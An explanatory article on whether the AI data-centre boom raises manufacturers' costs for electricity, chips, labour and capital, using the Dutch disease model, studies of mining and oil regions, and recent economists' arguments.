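# AI data centres and manufacturing: competition for electricity, chips and water

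## What data centres buy and how a factory pays for power

An AI data centre is a building full of servers whose specialised chips train and run artificial-intelligence models. This processing work, called compute, is either sold as a service or used by the owner. It requires chips, electricity, cooling water and a grid connection, all of which factories also need. The rapid growth of data centres since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has therefore raised the question of whether they push up manufacturers' costs enough to cause deindustrialisation. Deindustrialisation here means that manufacturing output or employment is lower than it would have been without the data-centre boom, so an industry can suffer it even while its output grows. Economists have studied a similar problem, known as Dutch disease, in countries whose other exporters shrank after they discovered oil or gas.

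### Chips, power, water and a grid connection

Most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on chips and the servers around them. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that a cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant.

By a rough calculation, electricity is a small share of an operator's costs. One kilowatt running continuously for a year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 at eight cents each, roughly what US industry has paid in recent years. Capital of $45,000 per kilowatt, spread over six years, comes to $7,500 a year before interest. On these assumptions, doubling the power price would raise the operator's yearly costs by 8 or 9 per cent. Few power-intensive manufacturers could absorb a doubling so easily.

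Servers draw power day and night. In the IEA's model, a server's average draw is P_idle + u × (P_max − P_idle), where P_idle is its draw when it has no useful work, P_max is its highest draw in operation, and u is the fraction of its computing resources in use. The load therefore never falls to zero. The IEA then multiplies by a factor for cooling, power conversion and lighting. This factor was 1.30 in the United States in 2025, which means the building used another 30 units of electricity for every 100 that reached the computing equipment. US data centres had 52 gigawatts of installed capacity in 2025 and drew about half of that on average. Operators fill their halls with servers gradually, and many begin with a larger grid connection than they need.

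Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. By 2027 a single rack of servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* compares the heat from one such rack to that of 30 natural gas boilers. Cooling by evaporating water uses little electricity, while closed systems with chillers use less water but more power, so an operator can to some extent trade one for the other.

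The grid connection often takes the longest to obtain. In many jurisdictions the wait can reach five to ten years, according to the IEA. A transformer takes two to three years to arrive, and a gas turbine around five. Some US developers avoid the wait for the grid by building their own gas-fired plants on site, but they still have to wait for turbines. To run reliably, such a plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand.

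### The size of the boom

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That was 17 per cent more than the year before, and use at AI-focused sites grew by 50 per cent. Data centres used about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh consumed worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

The newest forecast, from the IEA's World Energy Outlook of November 2026, is that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In April the agency's central forecast was 945 TWh, which is slightly more than Japan's entire consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The April report also forecast 1,008 TWh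 if AI spread faster and bottlenecks eased. The two publications use different sets of scenarios, so the comparison is loose, but the main forecast is now about the same as April's high one.

The United States has the largest share. Its data centres used 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory. The IEA gives 224 TWh for 2025 and projects 426 TWh for 2030. The whole country used 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to an official figure reported in TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026), so the IEA's figure for data centres is about 5 per cent of the total. The Energy Institute's annual report gives a higher figure for the same year, nearly 313 TWh, as Canary Media reported. Official data are thin. A 2025 Senate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, would give two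 federal agencies the authority to collect figures on what data centres consume.

Forecasts for 2030 differ even more. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent of US electricity, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, gives 9 to 17 per cent. The Berkeley and IEA estimates differ by 223 TWh, almost exactly the amount the IEA thinks all US data centres used in 2025. Both models build up from shipments of equipment, and the IEA took its method from Berkeley Lab, so the difference must come mostly from their inputs. When Smith and colleagues assumed that AI servers work harder and draw more power when idle, their estimate rose by 133 TWh. The IEA emphasises physical limits, including a shortage of high-bandwidth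 memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside AI processors.

Even the lower forecast is large compared with manufacturing's electricity use. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA projected that by 2030 the United States would use more electricity to process data than to make aluminium, steel, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined. Making primary aluminium, the classic electricity-intensive product, already takes far less power than US data centres use. US smelters made roughly 670,000 tonnes in 2024. At about 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, that took some 9 TWh, or 4 per cent of the IEA's figure for US data centres in 2025.

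Industry's demand for electricity is also growing, though slowly. US industrial consumption rose by 0.7 per cent in 2025, and Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) cites official forecasts of 1.2 per cent growth in 2026 and 2.7 per cent in 2027. Factories and data centres will be bidding for the same additional supply.

### The parts of a power bill

A large factory's electricity bill has separate parts, whereas a household usually pays one price per kilowatt-hour. A nearby data centre can affect each part of the factory's bill differently.

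The energy charge covers the electricity the factory uses. It follows the wholesale price, which is what generators charge before network and retail costs are added, though a fixed-price contract can delay the effect of price changes for years. The capacity charge pays generators to be available at peak demand, and each customer's bill depends on its share of that peak. In PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers 13 states from New Jersey to northern Illinois, that share depends on how much electricity the customer used during a few peak hours the previous summer. Network charges pay for lines and substations, and utilities often base them on the factory's own highest demand, whenever it occurs.

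Some regions divide the bill differently. Texas has no capacity market, so scarcity there shows up in the energy price. Where a monopoly utility owns the power stations, a regulator approves tariffs that recover the cost of the whole system. The regulator's choice of who pays for a new plant can matter more than any market price.

The example below uses two factories that each draw 10 megawatts at peak. One runs around the clock and the other runs eight hours a day. The prices are round, illustrative numbers: $50 per megawatt-hour for energy, $300 per megawatt per day for capacity, and $100,000 per megawatt per year for the network.

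| | Runs 24 hours a day | Runs 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in a year | 87,600 MWh | 29,200 MWh |
| Energy charge | $4.38 million | $1.46 million |
| Capacity charge | $1.10 million | $1.10 million |
| Network charge | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Average cost per MWh | $74 | $122 |
| Rise in the bill if the capacity price doubles | 17% | 31% |

A higher capacity price affects the single-shift factory almost twice as much, proportionally, as the continuous plant, even though the factory uses a third as much electricity. Unlike the continuous plant, though, the factory can avoid most of the cost if it can shut down during the few hours that set the charge or move its shift to avoid them.

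### Why the supply curve is flat and then steep

Grid operators in wholesale markets call on power stations in order of cost. Wind, solar and nuclear plants come first because an extra hour of output costs them almost nothing. Efficient gas and coal plants follow, then older, less efficient ones. The last plant needed sets the price for all of them. While several similar gas plants stand idle, the price hardly moves, because extra demand starts another plant with similar costs. Once those plants are all running, the next megawatt has to come from an old oil-fired unit or from a customer who accepts payment to switch off, and the price rises steeply. When those options run out, a higher price cannot bring more supply in the short term because new power stations take time to build.

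Economists measure the slope by the supply elasticity, the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by one per cent. A flat curve has a high elasticity and a steep one a low elasticity. For small changes, the effect of new demand on the price is roughly

price rise (%) = added demand (%) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where the demand elasticity is the percentage by which existing users cut back when the price rises by one per cent.

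The IEA's forecast for US data centres implies 202 TWh of extra demand between 2025 and 2030, or 4.8 per cent of national consumption in 2025. If all of it arrived at once and other users had a demand elasticity of 0.2, the effect would depend on the elasticity of supply. With a supply elasticity of 2, the price would rise by about 2 per cent and other users would give up 0.4 per cent of national consumption. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, the price would rise by 12 per cent and they would give up 2.4 per cent. In the second case, half of the data centres' extra electricity would come from additional generation and half from households, shops and factories using less. The elasticities are invented, but the example illustrates why people who expect the same growth in demand can disagree about the harm.

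The curve flattens over time because investors respond to high prices by building more generating capacity. How quickly they can build depends on the same turbines, transformers and grid connections that data centres are waiting for. More demand can also lower bills. The IEA points out that when a system has spare capacity, steady new load spreads the fixed costs of power stations and lines over more units of electricity. In a tight system, new load triggers new investment, and prices may rise.

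### Electricity's share of costs

Electricity is a small expense for manufacturing as a whole. US factories spend about one per cent of the value of their shipments on it, or roughly two per cent of their value added, which excludes materials bought from other firms. The share varies widely among factories. The table assumes typical electricity needs, a power price of $50 per megawatt-hour and round product prices.

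| Product | Electricity per tonne | Cost of that electricity | Product price per tonne | Electricity's share | Added cost if power rises by $10 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 14 MWh | $700 | $2,500 | 28% | $140 |
| Steel from electric furnaces | 0.6 MWh | $30 | $750 | 4% | $6 |
| Cement | 0.1 MWh | $5 | $150 | 3% | $1 |

Aluminium smelting depends unusually heavily on electricity because it uses electrolysis, in which a current separates the metal from its oxide, and burning fuel cannot replace that current. Electricity is commonly estimated at 30 to 40 per cent of production costs at actual smelters. An extra $140 a tonne for electricity can exceed a smelter's whole profit margin in a poor year. Electric steel mills melt scrap, which takes far less energy than extracting metal from ore, and scrap is their main expense. A cement plant heats its kiln by burning fuel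 and uses electricity mainly for grinding.

A factory's exposure to power prices depends both on electricity's share of its costs and on whether the owner can pass an increase on to customers. Aluminium competes on world markets, so a smelter in Kentucky cannot raise its prices when local power becomes more expensive. Cement is heavy and cheap, so away from ports and borders its makers compete mostly with neighbours who pay similar rates for power, which makes an increase easier to pass on.

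### Local inputs and world markets

Transmission lines limit how far electricity can be sent, so national averages understate the competition near data centres, while a factory two states away may be unaffected. Data centres use about 5 per cent of the electricity in the United States but 25 per cent in Virginia, where their share could reach 41 to 59 per cent by 2030, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. In Oregon, their share rose from about 3 per cent to about 23 per cent in a decade, and they accounted for 96 per cent of the growth in power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). Competition is even more local for spare substation capacity and for water, which is rarely moved far beyond its river basin or aquifer.

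Chips, by contrast, are light and valuable, and a few firms sell them worldwide, so when data centres bid up the price of memory, a carmaker in Germany pays more whether or not there is a data centre nearby. Transformers and gas turbines also sell across borders, though less freely. Natural gas is partly regional, because pipelines tie it to a region and moving it between regions by tanker adds to the cost. Many factories burn gas for heat, and it is likely to supply around 60 per cent of the electricity for US data centres by 2030, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

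When a local input becomes scarce, costs rise for nearby factories but not for their rivals elsewhere. Tradable industries then lose orders to those rivals, and production can move even if world output stays the same. More expensive chips raise costs for every carmaker at once, so they don't put any country's producers at a disadvantage, and producers can pass more of the increase on to buyers. Manufacturers are harmed instead by lower sales of everything that contains a chip, or by production lines stopping because the parts have gone to other buyers.

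## The Dutch disease model and competition for inputs

*The Economist* coined the phrase "Dutch disease" in 1977 to describe the troubles of Dutch manufacturers after the country's natural gas boom. Most later work starts from the model in Corden and Neary's *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982). They asked what happens to a country's other exporters when one export industry suddenly becomes more productive. Their examples were mostly oil, gas and minerals, but the reasoning also applies to booms in industries that don't extract natural resources.

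### Three sectors and two effects

The model economy produces energy, manufactured goods and services. Energy and manufactured goods trade at world prices, which the country is too small to affect. Services are not traded internationally, so local supply and demand set their price. If wages rise, a restaurant can charge more, but a factory must still sell at the world price and absorb the higher wage.

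In the simplest version of the model, workers can move freely between sectors but capital cannot, because a steel mill cannot be used to extract gas. Wages adjust until everyone has a job. The boom is a one-off improvement in the energy industry's technology that lets the same workers and equipment produce more.

Energy firms now earn more from each worker, so they offer higher wages and hire people away from factories and service firms. This is the resource movement effect. Corden and Neary call the resulting loss of factory output "direct deindustrialisation".

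The boom also makes the country richer, and people spend part of the extra income on services, which is the spending effect. Demand for services rises just as service firms have lost staff, so the price of services rises. Service firms can then afford to hire again, wages go up a second time, and factories lose more workers, which is called indirect deindustrialisation. Economists call the rise in the price of services relative to tradable goods a real appreciation. In the model, it is a symptom of the economy adjusting to the boom, though commentators often blame it for the decline of industry.

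A small invented economy shows roughly how large the effects are. Out of every 100 workers, 10 produce energy, 30 work in factories and 60 work in services. Wages are half of each sector's revenue, and households always spend 60 per cent of their income on services. The calculation uses Cobb-Douglas functions, the standard textbook form, for production and household choice. Energy technology then improves by 10 per cent.

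| | Before the boom | After the resource movement effect | After service prices adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy workers | 10.0 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Factory workers | 30.0 | 29.4 | 28.5 |
| Service workers | 60.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| Wage, in manufactured goods (index) | 100.0 | 101.0 | 102.6 |

Factories end up with 5 per cent fewer workers and about 2.5 per cent less output, while national income rises by roughly 1 per cent. Most of the loss comes in the second step. Services end at their original size only because of the functions chosen here; in general they can grow or shrink, depending on which effect is stronger. In this version of the model, manufacturing shrinks whenever either effect is present, and the country's trade balance in manufactured goods gets worse.

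The relative size of the two effects varies from boom to boom. Corden and Neary thought that the spending effect dominated in Britain, because North Sea oil needed few workers or other resources from the rest of the economy. If foreign investors finance the boom and take their profits home, the spending effect is weaker. If high wages have caused unemployment, energy firms can hire the unemployed, and the resource movement effect disappears.

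### When capital can move too

Over a longer period, capital also moves between sectors as investors stop replacing machines in one and buy them for another, and some of the model's short-run results then reverse.

Suppose that manufacturing and services share a pool of capital while the energy industry has its own. There are 90 machines and 90 workers outside energy. A factory uses two machines per worker, and a service firm uses one machine for every two workers. With 30 people in factories and 60 in services, every machine is in use. If energy firms hire three of these workers, the remaining 87 still have 90 machines to run. At unchanged prices, they can use them all only if some workers move to manufacturing, which has more machines per worker. Factories then employ 31 people and services employ 56. Manufacturing has grown, a result that Corden and Neary call "pro-industrialisation".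 The spending effect still tends to shrink manufacturing, so the net outcome depends on which effect is larger.

If manufacturing has fewer machines per worker than services, it still shrinks, as in the simple version. But the resource movement effect makes services cheaper instead of more expensive, and the spending effect lowers wages instead of raising them.

When capital moves freely among all three sectors, the paper finds only "a weak presumption" that manufacturing shrinks. Competition from the energy industry for labour and capital always reduces factory output. The extra spending and changes in the price of services can each raise or lower output, though at least one of them always lowers it. The loss is certain only if manufacturing's capital per worker lies between that of energy and that of services. The model therefore predicts that manufacturing contracts in the short run but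 only probably in the long run, a weaker claim than its reputation suggests.

Priewe (2026), in *Searching for a New Theory of Dutch disease after Corden and Neary*, makes the opposite criticism, that the model understates the damage. The model has no money, saving or investment and covers a single period, so it cannot show what happens when the boom ends. Corden and Neary never claimed that the boom does lasting harm, and in their model the country as a whole gains. Priewe argues that some countries do suffer lasting harm, because factories that close during the boom do not reopen in the bust and their workers' knowledge is lost. The article also lists several things that soften the squeeze, such as saving part of the export revenue abroad or spending it on imported machinery that makes the country's factories more productive.

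### When energy is also an input

So far the model has assumed that no industry uses energy as an input. Corden and Neary drop that assumption in a short passage near the end of the paper, where a rise in energy prices causes the boom and other industries buy energy to produce their goods.

For those industries, more expensive energy has the same effect as worse technology, because the same labour and capital earn them less after they have paid for energy. They hire fewer workers, which partly offsets the energy industry's upward pull on wages. Their lower earnings also reduce national income and so spending on services, which lowers service prices. More expensive energy therefore counteracts the boom's effect on wages and service prices, and the net result depends on which effect is larger. Manufacturing loses from both the boom and the higher cost of energy, so more expensive energy adds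 to deindustrialisation.

Bruno (1981), in *Adjustment and Structural Change Under Supply Shocks*, distinguishes the effects of a resource boom from those of a rise in the price of an input. A resource boom can cause deindustrialisation by increasing a country's wealth, as can any other windfall, such as an unexpected transfer from abroad. A rise in the price of an input can also cause deindustrialisation, "but for a different reason", and it can hurt countries that export the input as well as those that import it. Labour and capital move from industries that use a lot of the input to those that use little, which may expand. The effect on investment depends mainly on whether firms expect the higher price to last. If it does last, wages have to fall in the long run, because investors will not accept a lower return at home than they can earn abroad.

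The AI case differs from both. In Corden and Neary's passage, the booming industry sells energy, and the boom consists of a rise in the energy price. A data centre operator buys energy, and its purchases push up the price of power as a side effect. This raises the operator's own costs and benefits the owners of power stations. The effect on foreign competition also differs, because a rise in the world oil price raises costs for factories everywhere, while a rise in local power prices does not affect the costs of rivals abroad.

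### Electricity in the place of labour

The simple version of the model fits the AI case better if electricity replaces labour as the input that every sector shares. Corden and Neary call their mobile input labour but note that other interpretations are possible. Power is a small part of a data centre operator's costs, so the operator can outbid most factories for it, much as energy firms outbid factories for workers. This is the input channel, the part of the squeeze that works through inputs other than labour. It matters only if the supply of the input responds weakly to its price.

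The extreme case is a supply that does not respond at all. Imagine a region whose power stations produce 10 TWh a year, all of which factories buy at $50 per megawatt-hour. The factories have a demand elasticity of −0.5 (the minus sign marks a cut in use). Data centres then arrive and take 2 TWh whatever it costs. That leaves 8 TWh for the factories, and the price P has to rise until they want no more than that:

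8 = 10 × (P ÷ 50)^(−0.5), so P = 50 × (10 ÷ 8)² ≈ $78

The price rises by 56 per cent. The earlier rule of thumb for small changes would give 40 per cent, which is too low because this change is large. If supply could grow, the price would rise less.

Cost per unit rises by 1.1 per cent for a factory that spends 2 per cent of its costs on electricity, and by about 20 per cent for a smelter that spends 35 per cent. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that the plant keeps using the same inputs per unit. A plant that can save power or switch to another fuel will have a somewhat smaller increase.

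| Per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factories' electricity | 10 TWh | 8 TWh |
| Factories' power bill | $500 million | $625 million |
| Data centres' power bill | none | $156 million |
| Power stations' revenue | $500 million | $781 million |

The factories pay a quarter more per unit of electricity and use a fifth less. They lose about $250 million in total, of which $225 million is extra payments for the power they still buy and $25 million is lost profit on production they give up. The owners of the power stations gain $281 million without generating any more electricity. If those owners live in the region, the region is slightly richer overall, even before counting the value of the compute, but its manufacturing shrinks. In the original model, too, the country becomes richer while its industrial sector gets smaller.

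A smooth demand curve also does not show which users give up power. An aluminium smelter producing 143,000 tonnes a year uses about 2 TWh. If the region had one, its closure alone would free all the electricity that the data centres want. The price would have to rise only until the owner chose to close the smelter, perhaps to $60, and the other factories would be barely affected. A modest price increase can therefore close a whole plant, so average prices are a poor guide to how much industry has been lost.

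Allowing capital to move between industries does not help smelters. In the earlier example, manufacturing grew because energy firms drew workers away and factories needed relatively few of them. When electricity becomes scarce instead, the same logic favours industries that use little of it. Smelters and electric steel mills contract, and some of their workers and capital may move to assembly plants, in line with Bruno's argument about raw materials. Total manufacturing employment could then fall by much less than employment in the power-intensive industries.

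### Firms near mines

*Mining Matters* (De Haas and Poelhekke, 2019) tests this extension of the model with data. It proposes that mining companies compete with manufacturers for labour and for other inputs in inelastic supply, such as electricity and transport. Governments provide much of this infrastructure and do not automatically build more when it becomes scarce, so firms may face delays as well as higher costs.

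De Haas and Poelhekke mainly used interviews with managers of 25,777 firms in Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Russia and Ukraine between 2004 and 2011. The managers rated how much ten things, including electricity, transport, land, finance, corruption and a lack of educated workers, held back their business. De Haas and Poelhekke converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, on which the average firm scored 28.8, and matched each firm to the mines around it. They then compared firms in the same region, sector and year with and without active mines nearby. Geology and world metal prices largely determine where and when mines operate, so the comparison is unlikely to reflect mines opening where factories were already struggling.

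Each additional mine within 20 kilometres raised the score of firms in tradable industries by about 0.3 points, meaning they felt more constrained. Firms selling locally, such as shops and restaurants, tended to feel less constrained. The added constraints on tradable firms also reduced employment. Moving such a firm from an area without mines to one with average mining activity (2.7 mines) would reduce its workforce by 2.2 per cent.

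By contrast, firms with more mines 21 to 150 kilometres away faced fewer constraints, and this included tradable firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of mines reduced employment at tradable firms by 1.9 per cent when the mines were within 20 kilometres and raised it by 6.9 per cent when they were further away. De Haas and Poelhekke attribute the benefits of more distant mines to new infrastructure and the spending of mining revenue across the region. For example, the Escondida copper mine in Chile needed large investments in the local power supply, which also lowered the cost of electricity in the wider Antofagasta region.

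The 2.2 per cent figure is an indirect estimate, because it combines the link between mines and managers' complaints with the link between complaints and jobs. As a more direct check, the same study used company accounts for over 100,000 firms in five of the nine countries and followed each firm as mines opened and closed around it. Each extra mine within 20 kilometres was associated with about 3 per cent lower employment at tradable firms, but this estimate was statistically significant only after the researchers dropped the largest 5 per cent of firms. Very large firms may be better able to secure the inputs they need, but having to exclude them makes the result less solid than the headline figure suggests.

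Administrative borders also mattered. A nearby mine raised a tradable firm's score by 1.4 points if it was just across the border of the firm's region, but by only 0.3 points if it was on the same side. This is probably because firms across the border compete for the same inputs but don't benefit when the mine's taxes are spent. Factories would be in a similar position if their county shared a grid with a cluster of data centres but received none of the taxes the centres paid.

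The study has a serious gap as evidence about AI, because electricity was part of its hypothesis but was not among the constraints that tightened most. Tradable firms near mines complained mainly about transport, educated workers and corruption. The results are therefore good evidence that a boom can hurt exporters through inputs other than labour, but weak evidence that electricity is one of those inputs. Repeating the study for data centres would also be harder. A mining company has to go where the ore is, whereas a data centre developer can look for places with spare power, which may also help factories there.

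### Oil and gas counties in the United States

*Dutch Disease or Agglomeration?* (Allcott and Keniston, 2014, revised 2017) gives a more reassuring picture of manufacturing as a whole. It tracks 3,075 American counties from 1969 to 2014 and uses confidential census records on individual factories.

They first estimated how much recoverable oil and gas lay under each county in 1960 by adding up later production and remaining reserves. They used this endowment instead of current drilling because a county's economy can affect whether it allows drilling. They then compared counties with more and less oil and gas as the national industry grew and shrank. The industry employed fewer than 400,000 people in the early 1970s and more than a million in the early 1980s. Employment then fell until 2002 and had more than doubled by 2014. Few other causes of local growth would follow this pattern of boom,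 bust and boom, and do so most closely in the counties with the most oil and gas.

The table gives the estimated effect of a boom in which national oil and gas employment grows 2.7-fold. It compares a county with one whose endowment is a standard deviation smaller.

| Outcome in the county with more oil and gas | Difference |
|---|---|
| Population | +1.2% |
| Earnings per worker | +1.8% |
| Employment in all manufacturing | +3.5% |
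| – factories that supply the oil and gas industry or use its products | +4.6% |
| – other factories selling mostly nearby | +4.3% |
| – other factories selling mostly to distant customers | −3.3% |

Wages rose, as the model predicts, and factories selling to distant customers shrank. The estimate of that shrinkage is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimated fall in their revenue, about 6 per cent, is too imprecise to rely on. Manufacturing as a whole still grew, because orders rose for makers of drilling equipment, pipes and cement and for factories serving the growing local population. Corden and Neary had anticipated this possibility, noting that part of manufacturing may not be tradable, so a boom need not shrink the whole sector.

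Allcott and Keniston conclude that there was no Dutch disease, by which they mean that the shrinking tradable industries also become less productive and local growth suffers. For a county with one standard deviation more oil and gas, they can rule out with 90 per cent confidence a fall of more than 0.39 per cent in the productivity of tradable factories in any census year. Employment in those factories recovered during the 1990s, and by 1997 the boom and bust had left no measurable difference between the counties. This counts against Priewe's argument that closures are permanent, at least within a large, rich country, though that argument is mainly about populous developing countries that depend on a few commodities. Under a looser definition, in which one tradable industry shrinks because another booms, the oil counties did have Dutch disease, but it was mild and temporary.

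The cost increase behind it was small. In the boom of 2007 to 2014, earnings per worker were about 2.3 per cent higher in counties with one standard deviation more oil and gas. Labour accounts for about a quarter of manufacturers' revenue, so their costs rose by about 0.6 per cent of revenue. The hypothetical electricity shortage above would raise an ordinary factory's costs by about twice that share of revenue, and a smelter's by more than thirty times.

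Data centres may also bring local factories fewer benefits than drilling does. Oil companies buy heavy equipment and materials, some from nearby plants, and employ many people who spend their wages in the county. A data centre operator spends most of its money on chips and servers from distant suppliers and needs few staff after construction. Nearby factories would then get fewer of the extra orders that kept total manufacturing growing in the oil counties, and would face more competition for electricity.

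## The view that data centres squeeze out other industry

Many economists credit spending on AI with keeping the American economy growing. Critics reply that the same spending holds other industries back by using up electricity, workers and savings they need. Economists call this crowding out. In August 2025 the economist Neil Dutta saw only "a bit" of it (Fortune, 2025), but by 2026 others were describing it as a main cause of weakness outside AI.

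### Dutch disease without a stronger currency

Popular accounts usually attribute Dutch disease to the exchange rate. *Will “Drill Baby, Drill” Deindustrialise America?* (Baldwin, 2026) describes this effect in the case of fracking, which let American firms extract oil and gas from shale. Production rose sharply from about 2008 and energy imports fell. Fewer dollars went abroad to pay for oil, so the dollar strengthened from about 2011. American goods became more expensive for foreigners, imports became cheaper for Americans, and the trade balance in manufactured goods worsened.

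AI does not fit this story well. Fracking reduced US imports, while data centres increase them, because many of their chips come from abroad. Foreign investors could still push the dollar up by moving money into American AI firms. But in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman sees no sign in the balance-of-payments data of a surge in foreign investment.

In *The Generalized Dutch Disease*, Anusar Farooqui, writing as Policy Tensor, starts from Baldwin's article and argues that a very large boom can harm tradable industries even without a stronger currency, though a stronger currency makes the damage worse. In his account, any such boom draws in labour, capital and other inputs and bids up their prices across the economy. Unit labour costs (what firms pay in wages for each unit of output) rise, tradable industries lose sales to foreign rivals, and industries that sell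 only at home expand. He names three such booms in the United States: housing and finance, fracking, and now compute.

His national figures show that tradable industries' share of the country's capital fell from 18.6 per cent in 1998–2002 to 16.4 per cent in 2015–2023, while their share of labour fell from 20.0 to 17.2 per cent. But these figures stop in 2023, when the compute boom had hardly begun, and Chinese competition and automation could explain much of the change. He also points out that unit labour costs in manufacturing have risen by 42 per cent since 2015, but that increase started eight years before the date he gives for the take-off in compute spending.

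As evidence that compute itself is hurting manufacturing, he points out that manufacturing jobs began to fall in 2023 and that industrial electricity costs rose by about a quarter over a few years. He compares the effect to that of the loss of Russian gas on German factories. The timing is at most weak evidence, because the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since 2022, which also hurt manufacturers.

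Policy Tensor thinks the net effect of the AI boom is "likely quite positive" and already sees productivity gains from AI in several industries. But he claims that manufacturing may lose while the country gains, as happens in Corden and Neary's model, so evidence that AI makes the United States richer doesn't refute him.

### What the state regressions show

Farooqui tests his theory on the two earlier booms by checking whether manufacturing's share of GDP fell more in American states where the boom was larger. Both variables are changes in logarithms, so each coefficient is roughly the percentage change in manufacturing's share that accompanies a 1 per cent increase in the booming activity.

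| Boom | Period | Coefficient | t-statistic | What the coefficient implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil production | 2005–2019 | −0.069 | −2.20 | Where oil output doubles, manufacturing's share is 4.7% smaller |
| Finance, insurance and real estate, as a share of GDP | 1997–2007 | −0.48 | −2.66 | Where finance's share rises by 10%, manufacturing's share is 4.5% smaller |

Both results are statistically significant by the usual standard, a t-statistic above 2 or below -2. But they are only correlations, and Farooqui mentions no controls for other differences among states, such as exposure to Chinese imports.

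Using shares of GDP creates a further problem, because shares always add up to 100 per cent. Suppose finance grows from 20 to 22 per cent of a state's GDP, a rise of 10 per cent. The share of everything else falls from 80 to 78 per cent, or by 2.5 per cent. If manufacturing falls in line with the rest, the coefficient is about −0.25, even if no factory has lost an order or paid more for anything. That is about half of the −0.48 in the table. The remainder is less than 1.3 times the standard error, too small to distinguish from chance.

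The oil result has a similar weakness. In a state where oil makes up 7 per cent of GDP, a 10 per cent rise in oil output adds 0.7 per cent to GDP and so cuts manufacturing's share by about 0.7 per cent. This alone gives a coefficient of −0.07. Oil is a much smaller part of most states' economies, but a large part in some of the states where fracking grew fastest.

Factories can therefore grow even as manufacturing's share falls. Allcott and Keniston found such growth in oil-rich counties, where only the factories selling to distant customers shrank. No single estimate holds for every boom. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Resources on Economic Outcomes*, which covers American states from 1936 to 2015, the short-run effects differed among oil and gas, coal, and farmland, and also between periods.

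Farooqui did not yet have the data to run the same test on compute. Once he does, comparing states could still understate the harm. The method misses effects that come through the exchange rate, as he notes, and also through interest rates and chip prices, because these affect every state at once. Power markets also cross state borders, so a data centre in Virginia can raise electricity costs for a factory in Ohio.

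### Skilled workers and investors' money

In September 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called for at least 100 gigawatts of new firm capacity (power stations that can run on demand) within five years, to supply both AI and a revival of manufacturing. Warwick Powell, in *The 100 GW Mirage*, thinks 30 to 40 gigawatts is more realistic. His version of the argument starts from a shortage of workers. Nuclear welders, pipefitters, civil engineers and high-voltage line workers are already scarce, and power stations, chip factories and transport projects all compete for them, so everyone who employs these trades has to pay higher wages. Regions that get no new power stations pay more for labour and electricity without receiving any of the investment.

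This is the resource movement effect in its original form, with data centre builders in place of oil companies. It probably most affects firms that want to build or expand a factory, since an existing plant needs fewer welders and electricians. It should fade when construction slows.

In "The Generational Force Hollowing Out the Economy", a June 2026 essay in *The New York Times*, Jennifer Harris, a former economic official in the Biden administration, argues that AI investment takes land, talent, chips, building materials and, above all, capital. She says this investment will exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, and that it partly causes the economic weakness elsewhere that it is commonly thought to offset. Her examples include housing, manufacturers' capital spending and finance for mid-sized businesses, according to *AI starving economy of resources* (Wendy, 2026), a post on an investors'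 forum. West (2026) made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee, warning that capital-intensive industries such as manufacturing would feel the loss of capital acutely while also coping with tariffs.

According to Krugman, when an economy is near full employment, extra borrowing by AI firms could raise interest rates because there is little idle saving to draw on. Other firms would then cancel projects that are no longer profitable. AI firms are less sensitive to the increase because their chips lose value within a few years. If interest rates rise from 5 to 7 per cent, yearly payments rise by about 6 per cent on equipment financed over five years, but by about 24 per cent on a factory building financed over 30 years.

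As evidence, Krugman shows that business investment in information technology has risen as a share of GDP since the start of 2023, while other business investment has fallen. During the 1990s technology boom, other investment rose too, mostly because foreign savings poured in. The contrast supports his explanation, but tariffs and the end of a subsidised wave of factory building could also have reduced investment outside AI.

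The American Action Forum's *A Quick Refresher on Markets* calls Harris's essay "fundamentally misguided". One objection to her argument would be that investors are moving money to where it earns most. Krugman answers that tax breaks subsidise data centres, and that private firms also make large mistakes, such as the $80 billion Meta spent on its "metaverse". But even a wise investment can shrink manufacturing, so this dispute is mainly about whether the shrinkage is worth it. The interest-rate argument could hold even if electricity became plentiful.

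### Four premises about electricity

The case that data centres harm factories through the power market combines four premises:

1. AI firms will pay far more for power than factories can.
2. Their demand arrives faster than new power stations and lines.
3. Factories cannot pass the extra cost on to their customers.
4. Plants that close seldom reopen.

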